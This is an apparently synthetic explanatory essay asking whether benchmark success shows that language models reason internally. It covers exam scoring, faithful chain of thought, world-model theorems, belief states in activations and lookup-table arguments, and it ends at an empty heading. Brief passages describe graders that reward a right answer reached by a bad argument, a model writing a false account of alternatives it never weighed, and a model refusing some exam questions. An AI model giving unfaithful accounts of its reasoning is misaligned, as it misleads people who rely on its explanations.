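# Does passing an exam show that a language model reasons inside?

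## From an exam score to a claim about what happens inside

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. After the words "The cat sat on the", it gives "mat" a high probability and "therefore" a very low one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks, and their developers report progress largely as scores on exams, many of which specialists wrote to be hard for people. Some readers infer from the now high scores that the models reason, while others reply that a machine for predicting words can only imitate reasoning. Both claims are about how a model gets from the question to the answer, but an exam score depends only on the answer.

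### How a model produces an answer

The network works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and adds information about the token's position. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds some information to each list from the lists at earlier positions, and a further step transforms each list separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations. It uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, stresses that writing a long answer involves only repeated use of the same function, which maps a text to a probability distribution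 over next tokens.

An intermediate step of reasoning could therefore be either a pattern in the activations during a single run of the network or text that the model has already written and that later runs take as input.

Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Truth and validity matter to this objective only insofar as they help predict what people wrote. Later training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. Prediction training corrects the model against human-written text at every token. In reinforcement learning, however, if the grader checks only the final answer, a bad argument that reaches the right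 answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

A reasoning model is a language model that has had a lot of this second training and writes out a long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Ordinary language models can also produce a chain of thought if the user asks for one or shows them examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats such prompting and the training of reasoning models as the two main ways to obtain written steps. According to Højer, developers of the recent models first train them on many worked solutions and then use reward to encourage long workings.

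### The exams and where the scores stand

A benchmark exam is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a good example because its organisers meant it to be about as hard as a closed exam can be. Scale AI, a data company that helped build it, says nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and 14% require the model to understand a diagram or figure. The public set has 2,500 questions.

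*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, the highest score recorded until then, although it refused 9% of the questions. It also reports a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in a run where an older model answered the questions Fable 5 refused. With refusals counted as failures, that score dropped to 55.56%. By late October the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had listed both exams as legacy tests and replaced them with HLE-Diamond, a set of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. Developers have meanwhile turned to research-level work for their announcements. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

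What we can infer from a percentage score depends on how the answers are graded. On HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis has a second language model compare the tested model's answer with the reference answer, and gives the point for a match regardless of the working.

"Humanity's Last Exam" warns that high accuracy on its questions "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence" (quoted in University of Sydney, 2026). The University of Sydney article goes further, asserting that there is "nothing underneath" the language in a language model. That is also a claim about what happens inside the model, and exam scores support it no better than they support the opposite claim.

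### What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?

People take a high score to support three claims, often without separating them:

1. The model's answers are right.
2. The model computed the answers through the intermediate variables that the questions call for. An intermediate variable is a quantity that a line of reasoning must fix on the way to its answer.
3. The steps that the model writes are the steps that produced the answer. Written reasoning that meets this condition is faithful.

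A very easy question is enough to show the difference: "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" The answer is Austin, and the intermediate variable is the state, Texas. A language model could produce that answer in at least three ways.

The model could have stored an association. Dallas and Austin appear together in a lot of text, often near the word "capital", so training by prediction may have left the network with a direct link from "Dallas" plus "capital" to "Austin". In that case nothing in the computation stands for Texas. Alternatively, some layers could turn "Dallas" into a pattern of activations that stands for Texas, and later layers could combine this pattern with "capital" to produce "Austin", without the model writing "Texas" first. Or the model could write out the steps. It would write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and the network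 would get "Texas" from the text already written when it produces "Austin".

A model can give the same right answer by recalling a stored link between the city and the capital or by first working out, without writing it down, that the city is in Texas. A right answer therefore does not entail that the model used the intermediate variable, the state. The same is true of a longer exam, because a long enough list of city-capital pairs would earn full marks on questions about every city in the United States. Logic alone does not rule out that a model holds a comparable list for a hard exam, and whether this is plausible is an empirical question.

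A model that reaches Austin by way of Texas may still give a false account of its reasoning. Suppose the network settles on Austin this way before it writes anything, then writes that it considered Houston and San Antonio and ruled both out. The answer is right and the network did use the intermediate variable, but it never weighed up the other cities. A model that relied on the stored association could also add the sentence about Texas afterwards, because worked answers in its training text look like that. Højer cites an experiment that gives this concern empirical support. On certain tasks, written steps that made no sense as reasoning still improved the results.

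A low score doesn't prove that the reasoning is missing, either. A model may write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Houston, and answer "Houston" because of what it wrote. Its written reasoning is faithful and passes through the right intermediate variable, Texas, but it is wrong about the capital.

Even the claim that a model's answers are right needs care, since a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. On single attempts, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model got credit for a family only if it succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants. The drop could mean that the models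 relied on the wording and never had the reasoning, but a model with a real but unreliable intermediate step would show the same pattern. Also, 73% of the remaining wrong answers concerned visual perception, where a model may have misread the picture.

### Internal causal structure, and what it would be to simulate it

A model has internal causal structure for a question if the intermediate variables are present in its activations and the answer depends on them in the way the reasoning requires. A pattern that stands for Texas might be present but have no effect on the answer, because the model links Dallas directly to Austin. To rule this out, a researcher would change the pattern so that it stands for California and leave the question unchanged. If the answer depends on the state in the right way, the model should now answer "Sacramento".

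The Dallas question is well known because of an experiment of this kind. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes an internal step in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku that represents Texas and that the researchers could manipulate. *Tracing causal structure in LLM generated text*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the same example but examines how parts of a small model's written working influence one another, rather than the circuits in its activations. Neither kind of result settles the other question. For example, the written steps might fit together neatly even if the answer came from somewhere else.

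These distinctions also help clarify the claim, common in this dispute, that language models merely simulate reasoning. In the weakest sense, a model simulates reasoning by producing text that reads like reasoning. It does this whenever it writes "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital must be Austin", regardless of what process produced the words. In a more demanding sense, the model gives the same answer as a reasoner to every question in some range, which a large enough table of questions and answers could also do. In a third sense, the model reproduces the reasoner's steps. It would then have a state that stands for Texas at the point where the reasoner thinks of Texas, and this state would lead to Austin as the reasoner's thought does.

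A model that simulates the steps of reasoning has internal causal structure by definition. Anyone who objects that it "merely" simulates reasoning must appeal to something other than the steps, such as understanding or consciousness, and that is a different argument. The objection is much stronger against a model that produces only the text of reasoning. People who raise it do not always say whether they mean simulating the steps or producing only the text.

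### Why the definitions of reasoning disagree

The word "reasoning" is no clearer. In ordinary use it implies a standard of quality. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes it as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to Aristotle's syllogism and to logicians' practice of drawing arguments as graphs, in which the steps are lines that connect points. On this older understanding, a process counts as reasoning because of how each step relates to the next.

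Researchers on language models have mostly adopted other definitions of reasoning, which vary. Some define it by the text a model writes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* uses the equation *T, A = M(x, C)*, in which a model *M* takes a prompt *x* and a context *C* and produces intermediate "thoughts" *T* and an answer *A*. Read literally, this includes a model that recalls Austin by association and adds a sentence about Texas, but excludes a model that uses Texas as an intermediate step without writing it down, because that model produces no *T*. *Interactive Reasoning* likewise reports a definition from language processing, under which reasoning means answering questions that need multi-step generation. The same sentence then uses the word in a different sense, adding that current models are not capable of "genuine logical reasoning".

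Other definitions are based on ability. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines reasoning as the ability to transform given information in a structured way to derive conclusions or solve multi-step problems, and observes that researchers judge it mainly from behaviour. This definition covers a model that gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas without writing that step down. It also covers a model that has only stored an association between the two cities, as long as the test doesn't expose it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) is broader. It starts from the human ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge, and divides the field into formal reasoning by explicit rules, informal reasoning by intuition and heuristics, and embodied reasoning, which depends on physical interaction with the world. A quick jump from Dallas to Austin might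 count as informal reasoning, so two researchers using different definitions could agree on every fact about the network and still disagree about whether it reasoned.

Closest to internal causal structure is the definition in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), on which reasoning is the capacity to generate and verify intermediate representations that connect the prompt to the output. The paper treats these as hidden variables. In standard notation, the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is a sum over possible trajectories *z*:

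*p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)*

For the Dallas question, *z* would range over the U.S. states that the model might represent, with nearly all the weight on Texas. This is what people usually mean when they say that a model worked something out. But an analyst can write a sum of this form for any system, even one that never represents a state, by choosing suitable values for *z*. Only evidence about the network can show that *z* corresponds to something in it.

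Højer thinks the problem goes deeper than loose wording. He notes that an influential survey by Huang and Chang defines reasoning both as a cognitive process that uses evidence and logic and as logical, systematic thinking, but then allows an informal kind that relies on intuition. He says researchers now use the word for a format of output, the long written working, regardless of the logic of the system that produces it. He proposes describing a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that assigns to each text of limited length a probability distribution over what comes next. What people praise as reasoning is then approximate invariance, of which he defines two kinds. A model has transformation invariance if a rewording that preserves the logic of a text changes the distribution by at most a small amount ε. It has inferential invariance with respect to a rule of logic if, whenever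 the rule leads from *x* to *y*, the model gives *y* a probability of at least 1 − δ, and still does under such rewordings. For example, asking for the capital of "the state that contains Dallas" or of "the state in which Dallas lies" should yield nearly the same distribution, with most of the probability on Austin.

The measures are useful because they give experimenters two numbers to estimate instead of a word to argue about. Højer draws a much stronger conclusion, that language models are statistical pattern matchers and that what they do is properly called "inference" in the statistician's sense of prediction from data. The formal description does not support this conclusion, because any system with a finite vocabulary and a finite window of text is a Markov kernel of this sort, whether it reaches Austin through the intermediate step of Texas or looks it up in a table. A system of each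 kind could even have the same values of ε and δ. Højer himself grants that such measurements would illustrate only the stability of the kernel.

His remaining argument is based on how models are trained. He points out that the objective of predicting the next token does not enforce logical implications and at most loosely enforces strong regularities in the data. This is true of the objective, but it does not yet establish what a network has to contain to meet that objective well. Researchers who accept the same account of training reach opposite conclusions on this point.

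## The view that good prediction requires a model of what produced the text

Some of these researchers hold that a network cannot predict text very well unless it models whatever produced the text. The best-known statement of this view comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, credits him with saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote him saying on a March 2023 podcast that predicting a token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People produced worked solutions and proofs by reasoning, so if Sutskever is right, a network that predicts such text well must have learned something about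 that reasoning.

### From prediction error to the writer's reasoning

The argument starts from how training scores a prediction. If the network gave probability *q* to the token that came next in the text, the penalty is −log *q*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

The next words in a text often depend on something the text doesn't mention. The last line of a physics solution may depend on a force that the writer worked out on scrap paper. A network that ignores the force has to spread its probability over all the answers that different forces would have produced, which raises its error on every text of this kind. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average error, so it favours any change that lets the network track the force. A network with a low enough error must therefore carry information about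 the quantities that shaped the text. If a person's reasoning shaped the text, these quantities include the intermediate variables of that reasoning.

Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, adds that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Anyone can write a line by multiplying 89 by 97 and putting the result, 8,633, in front. But a network processes the line from left to right, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict 89. Yudkowsky grants that GPTs, the language models behind ChatGPT, will fail at this for large primes. He uses the example to show that the writers' ability doesn't limit how difficult the prediction task can be.

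Yudkowsky also uses human errors as an example. If a pupil thinks that the largest city in a state is always its capital, a network predicting what the pupil will write about Texas needs to know that Houston is the largest city and that the pupil follows this rule, but it doesn't need to share the mistake. Yudkowsky compares the network to an actress who plays someone well enough to guess which errors they will make, without becoming just as prone to error herself. The view that a simulated character sits the exam relies on the same difference between what a network can work out and what it writes.

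Yudkowsky would find it surprising if the network ended up thinking as humans do, because its task is different from being a human, and harder. People spend hours or days on some texts, whereas GPT-4 has to predict each token in a fixed number of layers. His argument therefore supports the view that the network has information about the writer's intermediate variables, but gives no reason to expect it to go through the writer's steps in the same order. For example, it might predict the factors of 8,633 by a method that no pupil has ever used.

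### The best possible predictor and the trained network

The weak point of this argument is the phrase "low enough". A perfect predictor would factor every number on the list, but a real network doesn't, and its error is higher as a result. Which hidden quantities it tracks will depend on how much each one lowers the error and how hard each one is to learn, and the argument doesn't establish either. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay made similar complaints. One pointed out that its title is about what GPTs are while its reasoning is about the task they train on. Another thought that we can infer little from the lowest possible error about what a system of limited size can reach.

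Defenders replied that Yudkowsky meant to describe the pressure in training to predict better, which continues even after a network predicts as well as a person could. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that training on human text must limit a model to human ability. It doesn't help much with exams, because a network under this pressure may not yet have learned to track the force in a physics problem.

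Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* defends the view against people who call a language model "just" a next-token predictor. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but nobody thinks about reproduction while doing arithmetic. Likewise, the essay argues, training a network to predict tokens does not mean that it contains only facts about which token tends to follow which. The essay cites work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves.

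The line-break result shows that prediction training can produce an internal quantity that the text never states. But if we can't infer what the computation looks like from the training objective, we also can't infer that it contains a model of the subject. The essay says only that it "probably" does.

### What an agent's choices reveal

A theorem supports a firmer conclusion than "probably", though it concerns agents that pursue goals, not predictors of text. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of the world, however its developers trained it. The result addresses an old dispute in robotics, in which Rodney Brooks had proposed that a machine could act intelligently by responding to the world directly, without any internal model of it.

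The agent's world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities stay the same over time, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of these probabilities with limited error.

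A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth *n* or less, an agent with failure rate δ must have a chance of success at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

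Now let *P* be the true probability that an action in some state leads to some outcome. According to the theorem, anyone who can query the agent's choices can compute an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

*|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))*

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 at *n* = 2, which is uninformative because no estimate between 0 and 1 can miss 0.5 by more than 0.5. The bound falls to 0.11 at *n* = 51 and to 0.05 at *n* = 201. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect one, but the error at *n* = 201 is still at most 0.16. The guarantee is much weaker for rare outcomes. If *P* = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the error at *n* = 201 can be as large as *P*, so a capable agent may have learned nothing about such an event.

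The proof works by offering the agent either-or choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent gets a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can begin with action *a* and then have the door open at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or it can begin with action *b* and then have the door open more than *k* times. The first action commits the agent to one of these bets. A competent agent begins with *b* when *k* is 10, because the door will almost certainly open more than 10 times, and with *a* when *k* is 60. If we raise *k* one step at a time, a perfect agent switches from *b* to *a* at 30, and dividing by 100 gives the probability, 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, where the two bets are about equally likely to succeed, and δ limits how far off it can be. Each pull takes two sub-goals and the first action takes one, so 100 pulls correspond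 to a depth of 201.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 200. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the method seems to work even for agents that are good only on average. However, these agents were designed to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can extract an existing model, but not whether agents built without one acquire one.

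### A model in the choices and a model in the computation

The theorem applies to any system that makes the right choices, including one that looks them up. For example, a table could list the correct opening action for the lever goal at every value of *k*. Anyone could work out the probability 0.3 from where the entries change from *b* to *a*, but looking up an entry doesn't involve computing or using that number. Richens and colleagues claim to prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

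The list of cities and capitals that could earn full marks without any reasoning has the same gap. We could work out from its entries which cities share a state, since they share a capital, but a system that looks up Dallas in the list gets Austin without ever representing Texas.

The natural reply is that such tables are too big to exist. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. No network can store a separate entry for each goal, so one that succeeds across the whole range must compute its choices from something more compact, and a model of how the world works is an obvious candidate. This is a good argument, but it depends on the size of the range and on what a network can store. The proof uses only a small family of either-or goals for each probability,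 which a table could easily hold.

An exam also covers very little of such a range. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, didn't need to repeat a question a hundred times with one number changed, as the lever bets do. An exam can still support conclusions about the rest of the range, as a survey sample does, if its questions represent the range fairly and the model hasn't encountered them before, but both conditions need evidence of their own.

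### One-step goals and exam questions

Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem that is directly relevant to exams. It concerns an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes, meaning goals that its next action either achieves or doesn't. Such an agent's choices provide no information about how likely an outcome is. For example, suppose two levers open a door equally often. Pulling either one is optimal, and the agent's choice is the same whether the door opens 10% or 90% of the time. An agent can therefore be perfect at immediate goals without a world model, and although it may have one, its success is not evidence that it does.

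A multiple-choice question closely resembles an immediate goal, since the model gives one answer and the grader marks it. It differs in two ways.

A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, and we could count each one as an action, which would give the model's goals considerable depth. But in a closed exam, the only world these actions affect is the page, and each action just adds a token to it. A model of that world would contain nothing about Texas or physics. The theorem is more useful where a language model works as an agent, for example by running experiments whose results it can't control.

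One-step answers can carry detailed information about a subject if the questions ask for it. An examiner could ask, "Will the door open more than 30 times in 100 pulls?" and then ask the same about each of the other numbers. Together, correct answers would reveal the probability, just as the agent's first actions do. They would not show whether the model computed that information or stored the answers, which is the lookup problem again.

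### Random choices and a partial view

The original theorem assumes an agent that never chooses at random and always sees the state of the world. Language models usually pick their tokens at random from a distribution, and they receive only text or other data about the world. Cifuentes removes both assumptions, though doing so has some drawbacks.

The theorem still holds for an agent that chooses randomly, as long as δ is below one half. It fails at one half because the agent can meet the standard by tossing a coin between *a* and *b* every time. It then takes the better bet half the time, and an observer learns nothing from its choices. Below one half, the bound is somewhat looser than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 201, it is about 0.08 instead of 0.05. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering only two sequences each are enough to recover the probabilities,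 so the agent need not be as general as Richens and colleagues assumed.

In the result for partial observation, an agent that can't see where it is can still reach the lever as often as the goal requires by wandering at random. The only decision that matters is the opening bet, and the agent's policy must reflect the true probability to get it right. Cifuentes points out that such an agent could achieve its goal without being able to tell that it had. The proof also works only if there is no penalty for slowness.

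The goals in Cifuentes's argument refer to the real states of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, the conclusion could fail. In a world where every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy for goals about observations doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Prediction training is closer to the case of goals about observations, because the penalty depends only on text. Distinguishing two hidden causes doesn't reduce a network's penalty if the difference between them never affects what anyone writes.

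### Belief states in the activations

Shai and colleagues work out how much a predictor needs to know about a hidden cause that does make a difference, for data from a hidden Markov model. This is a machine that moves between a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. One of their examples emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading in the middle has to infer the position in the cycle. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal reader would give to the positions after seeing the tokens so far.

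After reading 0, 1, the ideal reader knows that the random bit comes next and gives 0 and 1 equal probability. After reading 1, 0, the reader also gives them equal probability, but because the cycle could be about to start or could have just passed its first step. If the next token is 0 in both cases, the reader who started with 0, 1 should then expect 0 with certainty, and the reader who started with 1, 0 should expect 1. A reader who remembered only the next-token probabilities couldn't tell the two cases apart and would soon make avoidable mistakes.

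If η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, the update after a token *x* is

*η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)*

Here *T⁽ˣ⁾* is a table of the probabilities of emitting *x* while moving from one hidden state to another, **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tokens from such machines. For one machine with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 final-layer activations reproduced the fractal, even for inputs they hadn't used to fit the map. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point. In another machine, many belief states share the same next-token prediction. The network trained on it still kept these states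 distinct, though it didn't need to do so to predict the next token. Distances between belief states accounted for distances between activations almost completely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), while distances between next-token predictions did so poorly (R² = 0.31).

This is the best direct support for Sutskever's idea, but the machines were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The researchers did not test whether the network uses the belief states to update its predictions. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the second machine perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, although ordinary training produced one.

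A later paper, *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), reports that networks of different architectures represent the smallest belief geometry that fits their data. When the mathematics of quantum states allows a geometry with fewer dimensions, an ordinary network's activations follow that mathematics, so its internal variables need not be ones a person would have chosen. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) derives the geometry for a broader class of generating processes, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that exchange information.

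Language models train on text about the world, though, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that prediction from passive data can only yield associations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, reply that text also describes interventions and their results. They invented a simple language describing 59,049 small causal systems and trained a transformer to predict its tokens. For 1,000 of the systems, the training data contained only noisy results of interventions, with no answers to questions about what would have happened otherwise. The network still answered such questions about these systems with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always guessed the average. In one example they report, editing the network's activations to change one causal link changed its answers to match the altered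 system. This refutes the claim that prediction training can never produce a causal model, at least in a toy language.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from toy networks to six openly available language models. They gave each language model 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Without further training, the language models' activations came to represent the belief states, and the best linear fit for each pairing of language model and hidden Markov model was between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief state at the last ten positions shifted the predictions towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. The researchers caution that they selected hidden Markov models that the language models predict well, and that the effect could come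 from the part of the belief state that determines the next token.

The predictions were less impressive than the activations. For the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, they were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that a rule of thumb about recent letters could do equally well without computing a belief state.

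## The view that matching patterns is enough to pass

Balcells and colleagues could not exclude the possibility that the model used a rule of thumb about recent letters, and other researchers expect to find such rules nearly everywhere in a language model. They think that training on text gives a network a huge number of regularities, and that enough of them will produce right answers to exam questions without any of the steps a person would take.

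### A machine that looks up every conversation

The extreme version of this idea is older than language models. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine taking an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether it is a person. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one side's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After the judge answers, it does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine's replies always make sense, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

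Someone with a list of state capitals can get full marks on one exam, but we normally expect a different set of questions to expose a student who has crammed. Block's machine has a sensible answer to everything the judge might ask within the hour, so no set of questions would expose it in that time. Even if we knew how a system would answer every possible question, it would not logically follow that it computes the answers in any particular way.

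Reasoning did go into the machine's replies, because the programmers had to think of them. Block compares the machine to a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and gives each the other's moves. If a language model worked like this, the people who wrote its training text would have done the reasoning. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's failing is in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, an observer could in principle detect the failing from outside, though a list of exam marks would hardly be enough to show it.

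### Why no real model is such a table

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different prompts of 100 tokens. Even at 17 tokens, there are about as many possible prompts as atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰.

Most of these prompts are gibberish, but the table would still be too large without them. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A network with a trillion parameters would then have one parameter for every thousand sensible sentences of that length. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different ways.

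Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers. That reply is fair for his purpose, but it doesn't support the claim that an actual language model is a giant table. A network could still store the answers to one exam if they appeared in its training data, which is the separate problem of contamination.

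The size objection also doesn't rule out a more modest proposal, that a system stores rules which each cover many questions. In subtraction, for example, a hundred rules about last digits, such as "if the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8, the answer ends in 8", cover every case of taking one whole number from a larger one. These rules exclude nine in ten possible answers, and rules about rough size exclude most of the others. Such rules take up very little room, and a system with enough of them could often give the right answer without carrying out the procedure that children learn at school.

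Block considered a hybrid of this kind, with a fairly small store of conversations and "a bag of tricks". He took the tricks from a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist by ranking keywords. If the user types "My father is afraid of everybody", the program ranks "father" above "everybody" and responds with a question about what else comes to mind about the user's father. Block thought that tricks could only postpone the point at which the store becomes impossibly large, but that this point might lie beyond anything needed to simulate human conversation.

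### Form, meaning and the fixed map

One reason to expect such tricks in a language model is the material it learns from. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish the form of language, such as the marks on a page, from its meaning, which relates the form to something outside language. In their view, a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and answers in one person's place. This works for small talk, but when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful reply because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a post about the debate that followed, traces the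 claim to an online argument in 2018 and notes that it has caused confusion as well as disagreement.

A grader marks the form of an answer, so if Bender and Koller are right, a model could pass without grasping what the questions are about. It could still work through the steps, because some reasoning depends only on form. If every blick is a dax and Tom is a blick, then Tom is a dax, whatever the words mean. Similarly, a network with no connection to Texas itself could represent Texas internally and use that representation to work out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The networks that Shai and colleagues trained also learned only from form, and they came to track the hidden states of the machine that produced their training data.

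Højer is similarly sceptical because he describes a language model as a fixed map from texts to next-token probabilities. In his view, any logic that the map enforces is only "the logic of the data". He attributes the better scores that come with long workings to the model being more expressive, which lets it predict its data more accurately.

Højer calls the map implicit because the parameters generate the probabilities as required, instead of storing them in a table. The account doesn't specify whether they do this with a collection of tricks or a general procedure. But it suggests that if the regularities in the map come from the data, a model should do well on problems and answers that resemble common text, and worse on rare ones that follow exactly the same logic.

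### Accuracy that follows the probability of the answer

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this prediction on tasks where probability should make no difference. For example, decoding a shift cipher means moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet, which works whether or not the decoded sentence is a likely one. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable. When reversing a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

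GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places appear over 100 times more often in internet text than ciphers that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not "exactly planned from the beginning" when it was written in the common cipher, but decoded the same sentence in the rare cipher as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

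GPT-4 had little training in long reasoning, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better than GPT-4, especially on rare versions of tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%). But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to write more tokens of working when the answer was improbable. A gap between common and rare tasks reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking the model to sort words that all began with "i" into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order.

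McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. A bias towards probable text may affect each token as the model writes its working, or which of several lines of working the model selects. Both models are now old, so these percentages are out of date.

The results show that the probability of the answer influences the models, but not that the models merely guess probable sentences. A model that did would almost never get an improbable sentence right, and o1-preview did so nearly half the time. The models seem to work out most of the letters and fill in the others with whatever is likely, as a person does when reading bad handwriting. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh", which gives the nonsense words "rakibo zlmqwe". It stated the right method and decoded the second word correctly, but it turned the first into the English word "ranker".

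*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to isolate such preferences. The researchers give small models strings of random letters, with the 26 possible shifts as candidate answers. Random letters fit all the shifts equally well, so any stable preference for particular shifts must come from the model.

### Riddles without a trick

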